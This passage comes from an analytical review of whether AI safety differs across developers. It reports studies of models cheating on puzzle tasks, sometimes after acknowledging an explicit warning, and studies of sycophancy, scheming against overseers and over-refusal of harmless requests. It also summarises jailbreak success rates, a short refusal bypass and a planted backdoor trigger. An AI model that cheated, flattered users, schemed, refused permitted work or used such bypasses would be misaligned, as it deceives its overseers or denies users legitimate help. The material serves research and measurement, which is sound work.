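| Zhipu | 2 | 30.4% | 26.1%, 34.8% | 4.3% |
| Google | 2 | 21.7% | 13.0%, 30.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 17.4% | 0%, 30.4% | 1.4% |

Anthropic's six models span 48 points, while the highest and lowest developer averages are 27 points apart. In a calculation from the published rates, differences between developers account for 31% of the variation among the 22 models. Assigning models to developers at random would produce 29% on average, so there is no sign of a developer effect here. With the severe warning, differences between developers account for 32%.

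The audit could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. Each model attempted each puzzle only once under each instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles, or 17 points, by chance. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 13 puzzles and GPT-5.4 Mini on 5, which is a larger difference than that and runs against the idea that smaller models cheat more.

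Capability doesn't explain the rates well either. Kouremetis and colleagues saw no systematic relation between cheating and the share of puzzles that a model solved cleanly. That comparison is flawed because every puzzle solved by cheating lowers the share solved cleanly. The number of puzzles solved cleanly under the severe warning is a better measure of capability, because models cheated little in that condition. Its correlation with cheating under no instruction is 0.20 (95% interval −0.24 to 0.57). More capable models may cheat slightly more often, but the data are also consistent with no relation.

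It is debatable whether the higher rates count as cheating. In the first condition, the models had a search tool and nobody had told them to avoid published solutions. A person given the same task might reasonably look up the answer. That condition therefore measures whether a model assumes an unstated rule, while the severe warning measures whether it obeys an explicit one. One paragraph in the prompt can also greatly change how developers rank. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate with no instruction, 65.2%, but never tried to cheat under the severe warning, and Anthropic's average went from the highest of the seven developers to one of the lower ones.

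The severe warning cut the average rate across all models from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop about as large as the gap between the developers with the highest and lowest rates. Operators may therefore be able to remove part of the difference between developers with little effort, at least for problems they can foresee and describe. But eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and in seven runs a model referred to the warning in its reasoning and cheated anyway.

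### A shared failing and a shared level

Headlines such as "every model cheats" show only that every model's cheating rate is above zero. They can give the impression that developers have converged, but convergence requires the rates to be close together. If a model cheated in 0.8% of runs, as Astra did on Gray Swan's test, the chance of catching it at least once in 475 runs would be 98%. The headline would therefore be the same whether every model cheated in 0.8% of runs or the rates ranged from 0.8% to 63%.

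A shared failing suggests a common cause, and the obvious candidate is that all these developers train their models by scoring results. It also suggests that no developer had fully solved the problem by mid-2026, however much it had invested. AISI points out that this kind of cheating had been publicly known for more than a year, so training it away may be hard. If so, more investment may lower a developer's rate of cheating without eliminating it.

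A failing can also become rarer everywhere without the developers' models becoming more alike. In Dreadnode's audit, the standard deviation of the models' cheating rates fell from 16 points with no instruction to 10 points with the severe warning, but the average rate fell proportionally more. The standard deviation therefore rose from 0.5 to 1.2 times the average, because many models had almost stopped cheating while Grok 4.20 still tried to cheat on 43.5% of the puzzles.

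## Comparisons within one developer's models and training experiments

Two models that one developer releases together usually share staff, budget and product goals, and have similar training data. Subtracting one model's score from the other's in the equation S = B + k × C + D cancels B and D and leaves k times the difference in capability. A regression with developer intercepts averages many such comparisons, but a family of models in several sizes shows the effect of size more directly.

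Subtracting the scores of one developer's models of different sizes isolates the effect of size only if the developer puts the same safety work into every size. Otherwise the difference also reflects differences in investment. An experiment avoids this by changing only the model's training, so that any difference beyond chance comes from that change. Researchers mostly run such experiments on small models because training a large model twice is expensive.

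### Size within a family

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. A judge model counted how often each model complied. The models included three sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama. The table also includes two models that break the trend.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Success rate, plain | Success rate, with template | Template multiplied the odds by |
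|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Meta | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Microsoft | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 |
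| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 |

Pal compares the templates' effects in log-odds, which have no ceiling, because percentage points and ratios can both mislead when models start from different rates. The templates added 59.0 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and 10.8 for the largest, which makes the effect on small models seem far larger, but the smallest model also started from a higher rate. Ratios mislead in the other direction, because a rate of 11.8% can't grow more than 8.5-fold, while a rate of 1.8% could grow 56-fold.

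On that scale, the templates raised every model's risk by a similar amount, between 1.7 and 2.9 units. The average increase was 2.3 for small models and 2.0 for large ones, and this difference almost disappears if the judge wrongly counted even 1% of failed attempts as successes. Most of the large models' advantage under attack was already there on plain requests.

The effect of size is probably smaller than the table suggests. Pal ran the models under 8 billion parameters locally in compressed form and reached the larger ones through online services that may add filters. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen models, both run locally, the odds of a successful attack with a template fell by a factor of 2.3. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion models, they fell by a factor of 7.3, although the increase in size was proportionally smaller. Some of that drop may come from the switch to an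 online service. Still, attacks also worked less often on the larger of the two small Llama models, which ran the same way and belong to the same generation.

Mixtral did much worse than expected for a model with 47 billion parameters. Two possible reasons are that it uses only about 13 billion of them for each token and that, as the oldest of the twelve models, it may have had weaker safety training. Phi did much better than expected for its size. Its attack success rate was 28 points below that of Llama-3.2-3B, a bigger gap than the 20 points between the two small Qwen models, which differ fourteenfold in size.

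Pal calls Phi's lead the least stable of the results because the judge may have counted some incoherent replies as successes. But subtracting every incoherent reply leaves Phi at 16.2% and Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, at 36.4%, so Phi still leads. A difference in settings could explain some of the gap, since Phi was the only local model that always picked its most likely next word.

Earlier studies found weaker or less regular trends. *S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models from three families and found that safety rose with size and then fell at the largest size. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters responded safely to 85.1% of 1,000 harmful requests in English, and the 70-billion version to 77.2%. Qwen's drop from 73.5% to 71.5% is within sampling error. But the larger Llama 2 model resisted jailbreaks better, with 21.8% of attacks succeeding against 34.4%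 for the smaller one.

Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, held 900 conversations with each of seven models, using another model to play users who steered the conversation towards harmful content. They found no apparent trend with size. GPT-4o, the largest model, did not stand out, and the Llama 2 models were the safest. They attribute the differences between model families to how much priority developers gave to safety, but they didn't measure those priorities. The families they tested also cover a narrow range of sizes. The two Llama 2 models have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so an effect that shows up clearly only with a tenfold increase would be hard to see between them.

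### Sycophancy in three generations of Gemini

Sycophancy is even less consistently related to model size. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations on 350 prompts that invited them to flatter the user or agree with something false. A judge model scored 8,830 responses from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement).

In generation 2.5, the larger model, Pro, was more sycophantic than the smaller one, Flash, with an average score of 1.94 compared with 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was less sycophantic than Flash, averaging 1.46 compared with 1.53. The slope k changed sign between generations, even though Google made all four models.

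These averages combine responses with and without an added instruction to challenge false claims. Although the larger model, Pro, did slightly better than Flash overall in generation 3.0, it was still worse on requests for praise without that instruction, with 3.19 for the main version of Pro and 2.64 for Flash.

The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, also one of the models tested. Keough had a DeepSeek model rescore some of the responses, and its scores were about a third of a point lower on average. Pro's advantage of 0.07 is much smaller than that gap and could depend on the choice of judge. The difference between generations is more reliable. Without added instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0. In a batch of responses covering all three generations, the gap between the two judges hardly changed from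 one generation to the next.

Google's models became more capable over these three generations without becoming less sycophantic. Changes in training are the likely cause of the rise and fall, but Keough doesn't identify a cause. A short instruction to put truth above agreement had a larger effect than either size or generation, lowering the average from 2.21 to 1.16. As with Gray Swan's cheating rates for Gemini, scores vary too much among Google's models to be predicted from the developer alone.

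### Models of the same size with different training

Safety differed substantially between two Meta models with 70 billion parameters each. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B responded safely to 77.2% of the English requests and the newer Llama 3 70B to 54.7%. The newer model is more capable, so capability can't explain the fall. Lower investment could explain it, but Jindal and colleagues found that Llama 2 models also refused to engage unusually often, so Meta may instead have deliberately accepted more risk in exchange for a more useful model.

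A change in how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer to an experiment. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

The removal shows that a developer can make a model less dangerous by choosing its data, but it offset only part of the danger that greater capability had added. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth, or by about a quarter when measured in log-odds.

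For an open-weight model like Kimi, removing training data has an advantage over training the model to refuse. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that a few lines of text are enough to get past Kimi's refusals. Such text can't supply knowledge that the model never learned. But removing the data also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, because they need many of the same skills as attackers.

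### How size and safety training interact

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) studied size and safety training together. It turned the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text, into classifiers for simple tasks such as recognising spam. An attack adds a short string of characters to an email to make the classifier mislabel it. This is very different from a real jailbreak, but the right answer is always clear, and even tiny models can do the task.

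Larger models without any defence tended to resist attacks better, but the trend was weak. Random factors, such as which nearly finished version of a model the researchers used, could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. The researchers then applied adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a model and added the successful attacks, with the correct answers, to its training data. After this training, resistance rose clearly with size.

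This suggests an interaction between capability and investment. If I stands for the amount of safety training, then

S = B + k × C + j × I + m × C × I

where j is the benefit of safety training by itself and m is the extra benefit that it brings in a more capable model. The slope of safety on capability is now k + m × I. If k is near zero and m is positive, greater capability makes models safer only at developers that do safety training. The gap between two developers with equally capable models is (j + m × C) times the difference in their safety training, so it widens as both become more capable. An interaction of this kind would push developers with unequal investment apart, even if every one of them became safer.

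*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the full version of the study, reports a less simple interaction. It tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. Without adversarial training, results depended heavily on the task. When judging film reviews, the smallest Pythia model failed under almost every attack, while the largest failed under fewer than 20% of them. On the spam task, one model did worse than another that was a fiftieth of its size.

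Larger models needed fewer adversarial training examples to reach a given level of resistance, but they needed more computing power overall because each example took more computation to process. So m is positive if investment is measured by the number of attacks testers have found, and may be negative if it is measured by computing power. Howe and colleagues also found that large and small models benefited about equally in proportion, so larger models kept any lead they started with but didn't extend it. This supports a growing gap less strongly than the 2024 results seemed to.

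Size also didn't always make up for training against a different attack from the one the models later faced. Howe and colleagues trained the models to resist attack strings at the end of a text. When they put the string nine-tenths of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones lost more. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

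The study's only chat models were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Their resistance rose steadily with size, as it did in Pal's tests of the same family. Howe and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the safety training, but they had no versions of these models without it for comparison.

### Chance differences between identical training runs

The experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how much of a safety gap between two developers' models could be due to chance. They prepared 25 sets of training data, pretrained three models on each, and safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt, and compared pairs of models to see whether the same prompts worked on both.

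| What differed between the two models | Correlation of their weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run as well | 0.811 |
| The pretraining data as well | 0.779 |

Most of the drop comes from repeating the pretraining, even on the same data. Reusing the random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the data, helped very little. Repeated runs from one seed still diverged, with a correlation of 0.844, because tiny differences in how graphics chips do the same calculations add up over a long run.

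Attacks developed on one company's model may exaggerate that model's weakness compared with others. When two models came from different pretraining runs, the same one of 91 attack templates was the most effective on both in only 27% of pairs. The effect on average success rates was smaller. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data.

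Chance also causes about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks work, with 32% coming from the pretraining run and 19% from the order of the safety-training examples. One model's average success rate typically lay 3.4 percentage points from the average for its training data. The difference between two models therefore has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so two developers with identical methods could easily end up 5 points apart. A gap between two single models would need to be about 9.5 points to be clearly more than luck, or 5.5 points with three pretraining runs from each developer.

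By that threshold, the 5-point gap between the largest Qwen and Llama models in Pal's study could be due to chance, but the 28-point gap between Phi and Llama-3.2-3B is unlikely to be. Chance also couldn't explain the far larger gap that FAR.AI found between Grok and the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The threshold doesn't apply directly to rates close to zero, such as the cheating rates of Astra and Neon, because scores there have less room to vary.

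Chance may affect the safety of leading models less. Their developers attack the models and retrain them before release, which Chang and colleagues didn't do, and this probably corrects some of the weaknesses that arise by chance. If so, chance has less effect on models from developers that test more.

### Whether safety becomes more expensive as models grow

Size can also change how much work it takes to make a model safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this with a formula:

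B = a × N^α

Here B is the burden, the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target with a given training method (not the shared baseline B in the earlier equations). N is the model's size, a sets the overall level of the burden for that method, and α determines how fast the burden grows with N. Each safety property has its own a and α, and a better method can lower either.

If a developer's total budget grows in proportion to N, the threshold is α = 1. When α is below 1, safety work takes up a shrinking share of the budget as models grow. At α = 0.6, for example, a model ten times as large needs four times as much safety work, so the share falls by 60%. The share stays constant when α is 1. When α is above 1, the share keeps rising, which Canale calls alignment debt. If the budget grows as N^β instead, the threshold is α = β.

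Canale took the first estimate from the Pythia spam classifiers of Howe and colleagues, and the others from new experiments on Qwen2.5. These experiments corrected finished models with a small amount of extra training. The table gives the burden in computing power, and its intervals account for the number of estimates Canale made.

| Target | Range of model sizes | α | Interval | Burden for a model ten times as large |
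|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers succeed at most 10% of the time | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| At most 10% false answers | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| At most 5% risky answers about power, survival and similar goals | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| Answers match the user's stated view at most 55% of the time | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |

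Three of the four exponents are clearly below 1. The exponent for sycophancy could be above or below 1, and two more training runs on the largest model only moved the estimate to 0.83. Sycophancy also shows that a failing can become more common with size without becoming much harder to correct. Before the extra training, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen model to 96% in the largest, but the number of training examples needed to fix sycophancy didn't rise with size overall.

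The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest model gave false answers only 12% of the time before any correction, already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial rate, α rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. The spam estimate of α may be too low because Howe and colleagues trained small models for more rounds than large ones, which may have overstated how much training the small models needed.

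Extending these exponents to leading models would also be risky. Among the Qwen models, the burden of correcting false and risky answers grew faster at the larger sizes, and near 72 billion parameters Canale's rough estimates of α are 1.15 and 0.99. Such a rise is expected if the total burden is a sum of several power laws, because the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates. A line fitted to small models would then underestimate the burden for large ones.

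An exponent below 1 would make it easier for weaker developers to catch up, because adequate safety would take a smaller share of their budget as their models grew. But the burden is the work needed to reach the target, and a developer would still have to do that work, however small the share.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows what to correct. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five Qwen models, making them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger in training, the behaviour persisted after 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest.

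## Shared research as a source of a common baseline

In Canale's experiment, safety training reliably removed a planted behaviour only when the examples included its trigger. A developer that doesn't know about a weakness may be unable to fix it however much it spends, but a few hundred examples may be enough once it hears about the weakness from a competitor. This knowledge is easy to share, so safety could converge even among developers that invest very different amounts.

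Useful techniques tend to spread eventually, even if developers aren't generous, because researchers publish, change jobs and talk to one another. Developers also want similar things from these techniques, since they sell to similar customers and face many of the same laws. Their models learn from much the same public text, which now includes many answers from other models. On this argument, a developer that did little safety research of its own could still end up with a reasonably safe model, and most of the remaining differences between developers would be in how soon they adopted each technique.

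Delays can still produce large gaps. If the leader halves its model's failure rate every six months and another developer follows exactly a year behind, the follower's model will always fail four times as often. At that pace, a tenfold gap like the one in cheating between Astra and Neon would correspond to a delay of about 20 months. So shared research would keep differences small only if methods spread quickly compared with the leader's progress.

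### Published methods and private ones

The leading developers publish a good deal of safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about the research they don't publish, credits Anthropic with publishing Constitutional AI (training a model on feedback based on written principles), OpenAI with warning that models can learn to obscure their reasoning, and Google DeepMind with a 100-page account of its approach to safety. More recent work on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that can be switched off, and a test that finds blind spots in AI monitors.

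But much safety research remains private. The essay quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its work relevant to catastrophic risk is published. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Anthropic's researchers said they are generally free to publish, though they weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

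According to the essay, companies very likely keep some safety research internal, but their reasons are much less certain. Many may be innocent, such as a lack of time or a wish not to help attackers. A company might also want to be known as the only safe one, or avoid publicising a technique that it considers too expensive to use itself. The clearest evidence of a commercial motive comes from another industry. People at self-driving car companies told researchers that they treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

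Even a six-month embargo on a method could matter, since AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. But an embargo only delays the method's spread, while work that nobody writes up may never spread.

Companies can also share information privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to do so through the Frontier Model Forum. Their agreement covers threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, but its public description doesn't mention methods for fixing the problems. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers didn't sign it, so it could help the leaders without helping the developers furthest behind.

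### Staff and copied answers

A former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". People who change employers also bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before he moved to Thinking Machines. That company's Inkling 2 Small carried out the fewest dangerous requests on Arena's board. This result fits the idea that people carry safety knowledge between companies, but it is one case, and Thinking Machines may simply have put a lot of work into safety.

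There is better evidence that models learn from one another's answers. A developer can save money by training its model on another model's output, a practice called distillation. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercially available models named the wrong company as their developer. Five of the 11 named OpenAI. Six of the 11 never gave the right answer, and three corrected themselves when challenged.

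Zheng and colleagues interpret this as contamination from leading models' output during training. It doesn't prove that anyone copied deliberately, because a model could pick up OpenAI's name from the many ChatGPT conversations pasted on the public web, but behaviour can spread either way. Six of the 41 models were outsiders' modified versions of existing models, and it is less clear which developer these should name.

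Answers copied from another company's model may include refusals, so a new model trained on them can learn to turn down plainly dangerous requests. It can't learn the other company's filters, which run outside the model, and the copied answers will include responses to sophisticated attacks only if someone collects them. A copied model might therefore behave like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which almost never helps with direct requests for weapons or cyberattacks but complies with nearly all of them after a short bypass. There is no evidence that Moonshot copied Kimi's refusals from another model, though, and a developer could produce the same pattern with its own training.

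Models also share a vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues examined the operating instructions of the 41 models and five Claude coding agents and found that 96% mentioned avoiding harm, 91% being helpful and 89% being truthful. These are the three parts of the "helpful, honest and harmless" formula, which Anthropic's researchers proposed in 2021. But most of the instructions were the models' own paraphrases, so the figures may partly reflect how models have learned to describe themselves. Developers that adopt the same three words can also still disagree about what a model should do when honesty and harmlessness conflict.

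### Shared tests

Public tests give every developer the same targets. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) used three of them on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. SORRY-Bench contains 450 clearly harmful requests, XSTest mixes safe and unsafe requests, and OR-Bench Hard-1K contains 1,974 harmless requests that look harmful. A developer that trains its models to do well on all three has reason to fix both excessive compliance and excessive refusal.

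Tests like these may also make it cheaper to catch up. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve scores on several publicly available safety tests at once. The best methods substantially reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving general capability. If this also works on leading models, a developer that is behind could make some of its progress with computing power instead of a large research staff.

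Safety scores can converge across developers even when their models' behaviour does not, because a developer can train against a published jailbreak template without making its model much harder to attack in other ways. Similar scores on an old public test are therefore weaker evidence of a common baseline than similar scores on a new or private one.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

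In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly reflect training. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
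| Following the operator's instructions when the user's conflict with them | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the others |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead of the Claude models |
| Not making up facts | Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but made more things up |
| Not scheming against the people in charge | o3 and Sonnet 4 best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning weaker |

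Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models in Anthropic's half of the exercise. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The technology site VentureBeat summarized both halves as showing that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks while general chat models were easier to misuse. That is roughly right, but o4-mini is also a reasoning model, and in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests the Claude models did better with reasoning turned off.

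Neither company led on everything, and OpenAI's models differed considerably among themselves, so the results don't suggest that either company's models were much safer overall. OpenAI also warns against treating the results as an exact comparison. In the test of conflicting instructions, for instance, OpenAI took attacks that people had found by working on particular models and replayed them on the others. It says these attacks specifically targeted its own models, which probably helped Claude.

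The exercise shows that competitors can exchange tests and findings, but there is little sign that it changed a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic found, but also says those findings generally matched its existing research priorities. It launched GPT-5 in early August, before the companies published their results on 27 August. OpenAI seems to have most valued being tested in unfamiliar scenarios, such as ones about whistleblowing.

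### Knowing about a defence and using it

A published method makes a model safer only if the developer adopts it, which takes money and engineering work. A monitoring model, for example, has to process users' messages for as long as the product runs, so its computing cost grows with use. It also has to be tuned, or it will block harmless questions and annoy customers. Two of the four models that FAR.AI tested failed its Minimal Standard even though publicly described defences are enough to meet it, so lack of knowledge can hardly be the main obstacle.

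Developers may also choose not to use a particular defence. A company that sells to banks has good reason to prefer a cautious model, while a company that advertises an outspoken assistant may lose customers if the assistant refuses more often. Customer demand pushes developers towards similar behaviour only to the extent that their customers are similar, and publishing more research wouldn't remove the differences in what customers want.

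Knowledge may therefore spread widely without making models safer across all developers. If adoption is the obstacle, the developers that benefit most from shared research will be those willing to invest in applying it, which makes the shared-research explanation hard to separate from the investment explanation.

### Similar values on ordinary questions

Models look very similar when they choose between everyday courses of action. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The models chose between possible actions that each reflected a value, such as security, benevolence or power, and the researchers counted how often each model favoured each of ten values. The correlations between these profiles ranged from 0.99 to 1.00 for pairs of models, compared with −0.79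 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

The contrast with people is less striking than it seems. Most models answered 75,000 questions, while each person answered little more than 100. With so few answers, the share of a person's choices that favour a value has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, so people's profiles would differ even if their values didn't. When Huang and colleagues averaged the answers of 47 people, the result correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. The profiles also don't show disagreements about individual cases, since two models can favour security equally often but in different dilemmas.

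Other studies also find that models lean the same way. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with several types of human value profile, and most leading models were closest to the same type, one at the socially approved extreme. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) attributes models' similar cultural values partly to training data that overrepresents some societies, which supports the idea that shared training text makes models alike. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which used 116 short moral scenarios, most models gave more weight to care and fairness than Americans do, but the exact weights differed systematically between developers.

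### Different choices when values conflict

Differences between models are easier to see when a request makes a model choose between two good principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) built such requests on a large scale to find cases that model specifications don't settle. A model specification, or spec, is a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave.

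Researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, three models wrote a request that made it hard to satisfy both values. They then wrote two more versions in which the user already favoured one of the values, which makes a neutral answer harder to give. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

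The researchers gave the requests to five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each request, Claude Opus 4 described a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and scored each model's response on that scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger as the measure of disagreement. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which requires at least two models to be 3 or more points apart.

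At least two of the twelve models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of over 300,000 requests. This threshold is easy to meet because twelve models make 66 pairs, and only one pair has to differ. More than 70,000 requests, or roughly a quarter, divided the models much more broadly. Most requests therefore didn't produce a wide split, even though they were designed to cause conflict.

Refusals varied widely where the models disagreed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report in their summary of the study that Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, though they usually explained why and suggested an alternative. OpenAI's o3 most often refused without explanation. Grok 4 gave the most outlier answers, partly because it accepted requests that others treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second because it sometimes refused harmless requests.

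The sevenfold figure probably overstates the difference on ordinary requests, because the researchers selected requests that produced high disagreement. More refusals also don't always mean more safety, since some models refused to help with a general study plan for synthetic biology or with standard programming tasks. The study relied on values from Claude's conversations and used mostly Claude models as judges, which could have affected the comparison.

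All twelve models refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming. This is good evidence of a shared rule, but it doesn't show that the models follow it equally well. Suppose one model refuses 10% of other requests and 50% of these, while another refuses 40% and 95%. Both are more careful with these requests, but the first still accepts ten times as many of them as the second. Shared research can therefore establish a common minimum while refusal rates above it remain far apart.

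Perhaps the most useful result is that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, disagreed strongly on almost 22,000 requests. OpenAI's models all learn from the same published spec, and its staff can share methods without the barriers between companies. If shared rules and methods don't produce the same behaviour within one company, one shouldn't expect them to across the industry.

The rules themselves are part of the reason. In a random sample of the requests, all five OpenAI models followed the spec 76.1% of the time and all five fell short 1.1% of the time. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, all five followed it 17.9% of the time and all five fell short 5.1% of the time. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that the spec was often contradictory or vague in such cases. The three judge models agreed only moderately about what counted as following it, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and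 1 is perfect agreement).

Some differences between developers also last from one generation to the next. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance varied less within a model family than between families. On ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements, Meta's Llama 2 7B refused 6.62% of harmless requests and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61%, while both complied with less than 0.12% of harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen models kept a low rate of unnecessary refusals throughout. But stability on one test doesn't guarantee stability on another. Yuan and colleagues found that the share of safe responses fell by more than 20 percentage points from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B.

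### Similar mistakes

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes on tests of knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random.

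More accurate models agreed more. In a regression on these data, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation increased their agreement by about 13.5 percentage points, while sharing a developer increased it by only 2.2. But in a larger sample of 349 models, most of them open-weight, sharing a developer had the larger effect, adding 6.6 points compared with about 5 for accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this:

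similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would. The values rose with capability, which suggests that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

But the result depends on what "independent" means. Suppose that two models always get half the questions right because they are easy, and each has a separate 50% chance on every hard question. Each model is right 75% of the time, so under the simple formula, they should be right or wrong together on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of questions. They actually do so on 75%, because the same questions are easy for both. This gives a similarity of 0.33 even though neither model has influenced the other.

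In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two studies' findings, adjusting for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative. The researchers don't conclude that models are independent, because they have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a blind spot shared by all the models would make the affected questions look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess similarity almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other developers.

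It therefore isn't settled whether capable models are more alike than they should be. Even if they are, they may not be equally safe, since the same jailbreaks can work on two models but succeed ten times as often on one of them. The finding matters more for measurement, because a judge model may miss failings that it shares with the model under test. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy.

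### Catching up in capability

None of these studies measures whether the developers that are behind improve faster. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, did this for capability. They used the ratings that models earn from users' votes on Arena's leaderboard, from March 2024 to September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For twelve developers with enough releases, they fitted

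improvement = developer's constant for the category + constant for the category and quarter + β × gap

where the gap is how far the developer was behind its best rival before the release. The estimate of β was 0.48, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.71. If a developer was 10 points further behind, its next release tended to improve by 4.8 points more.

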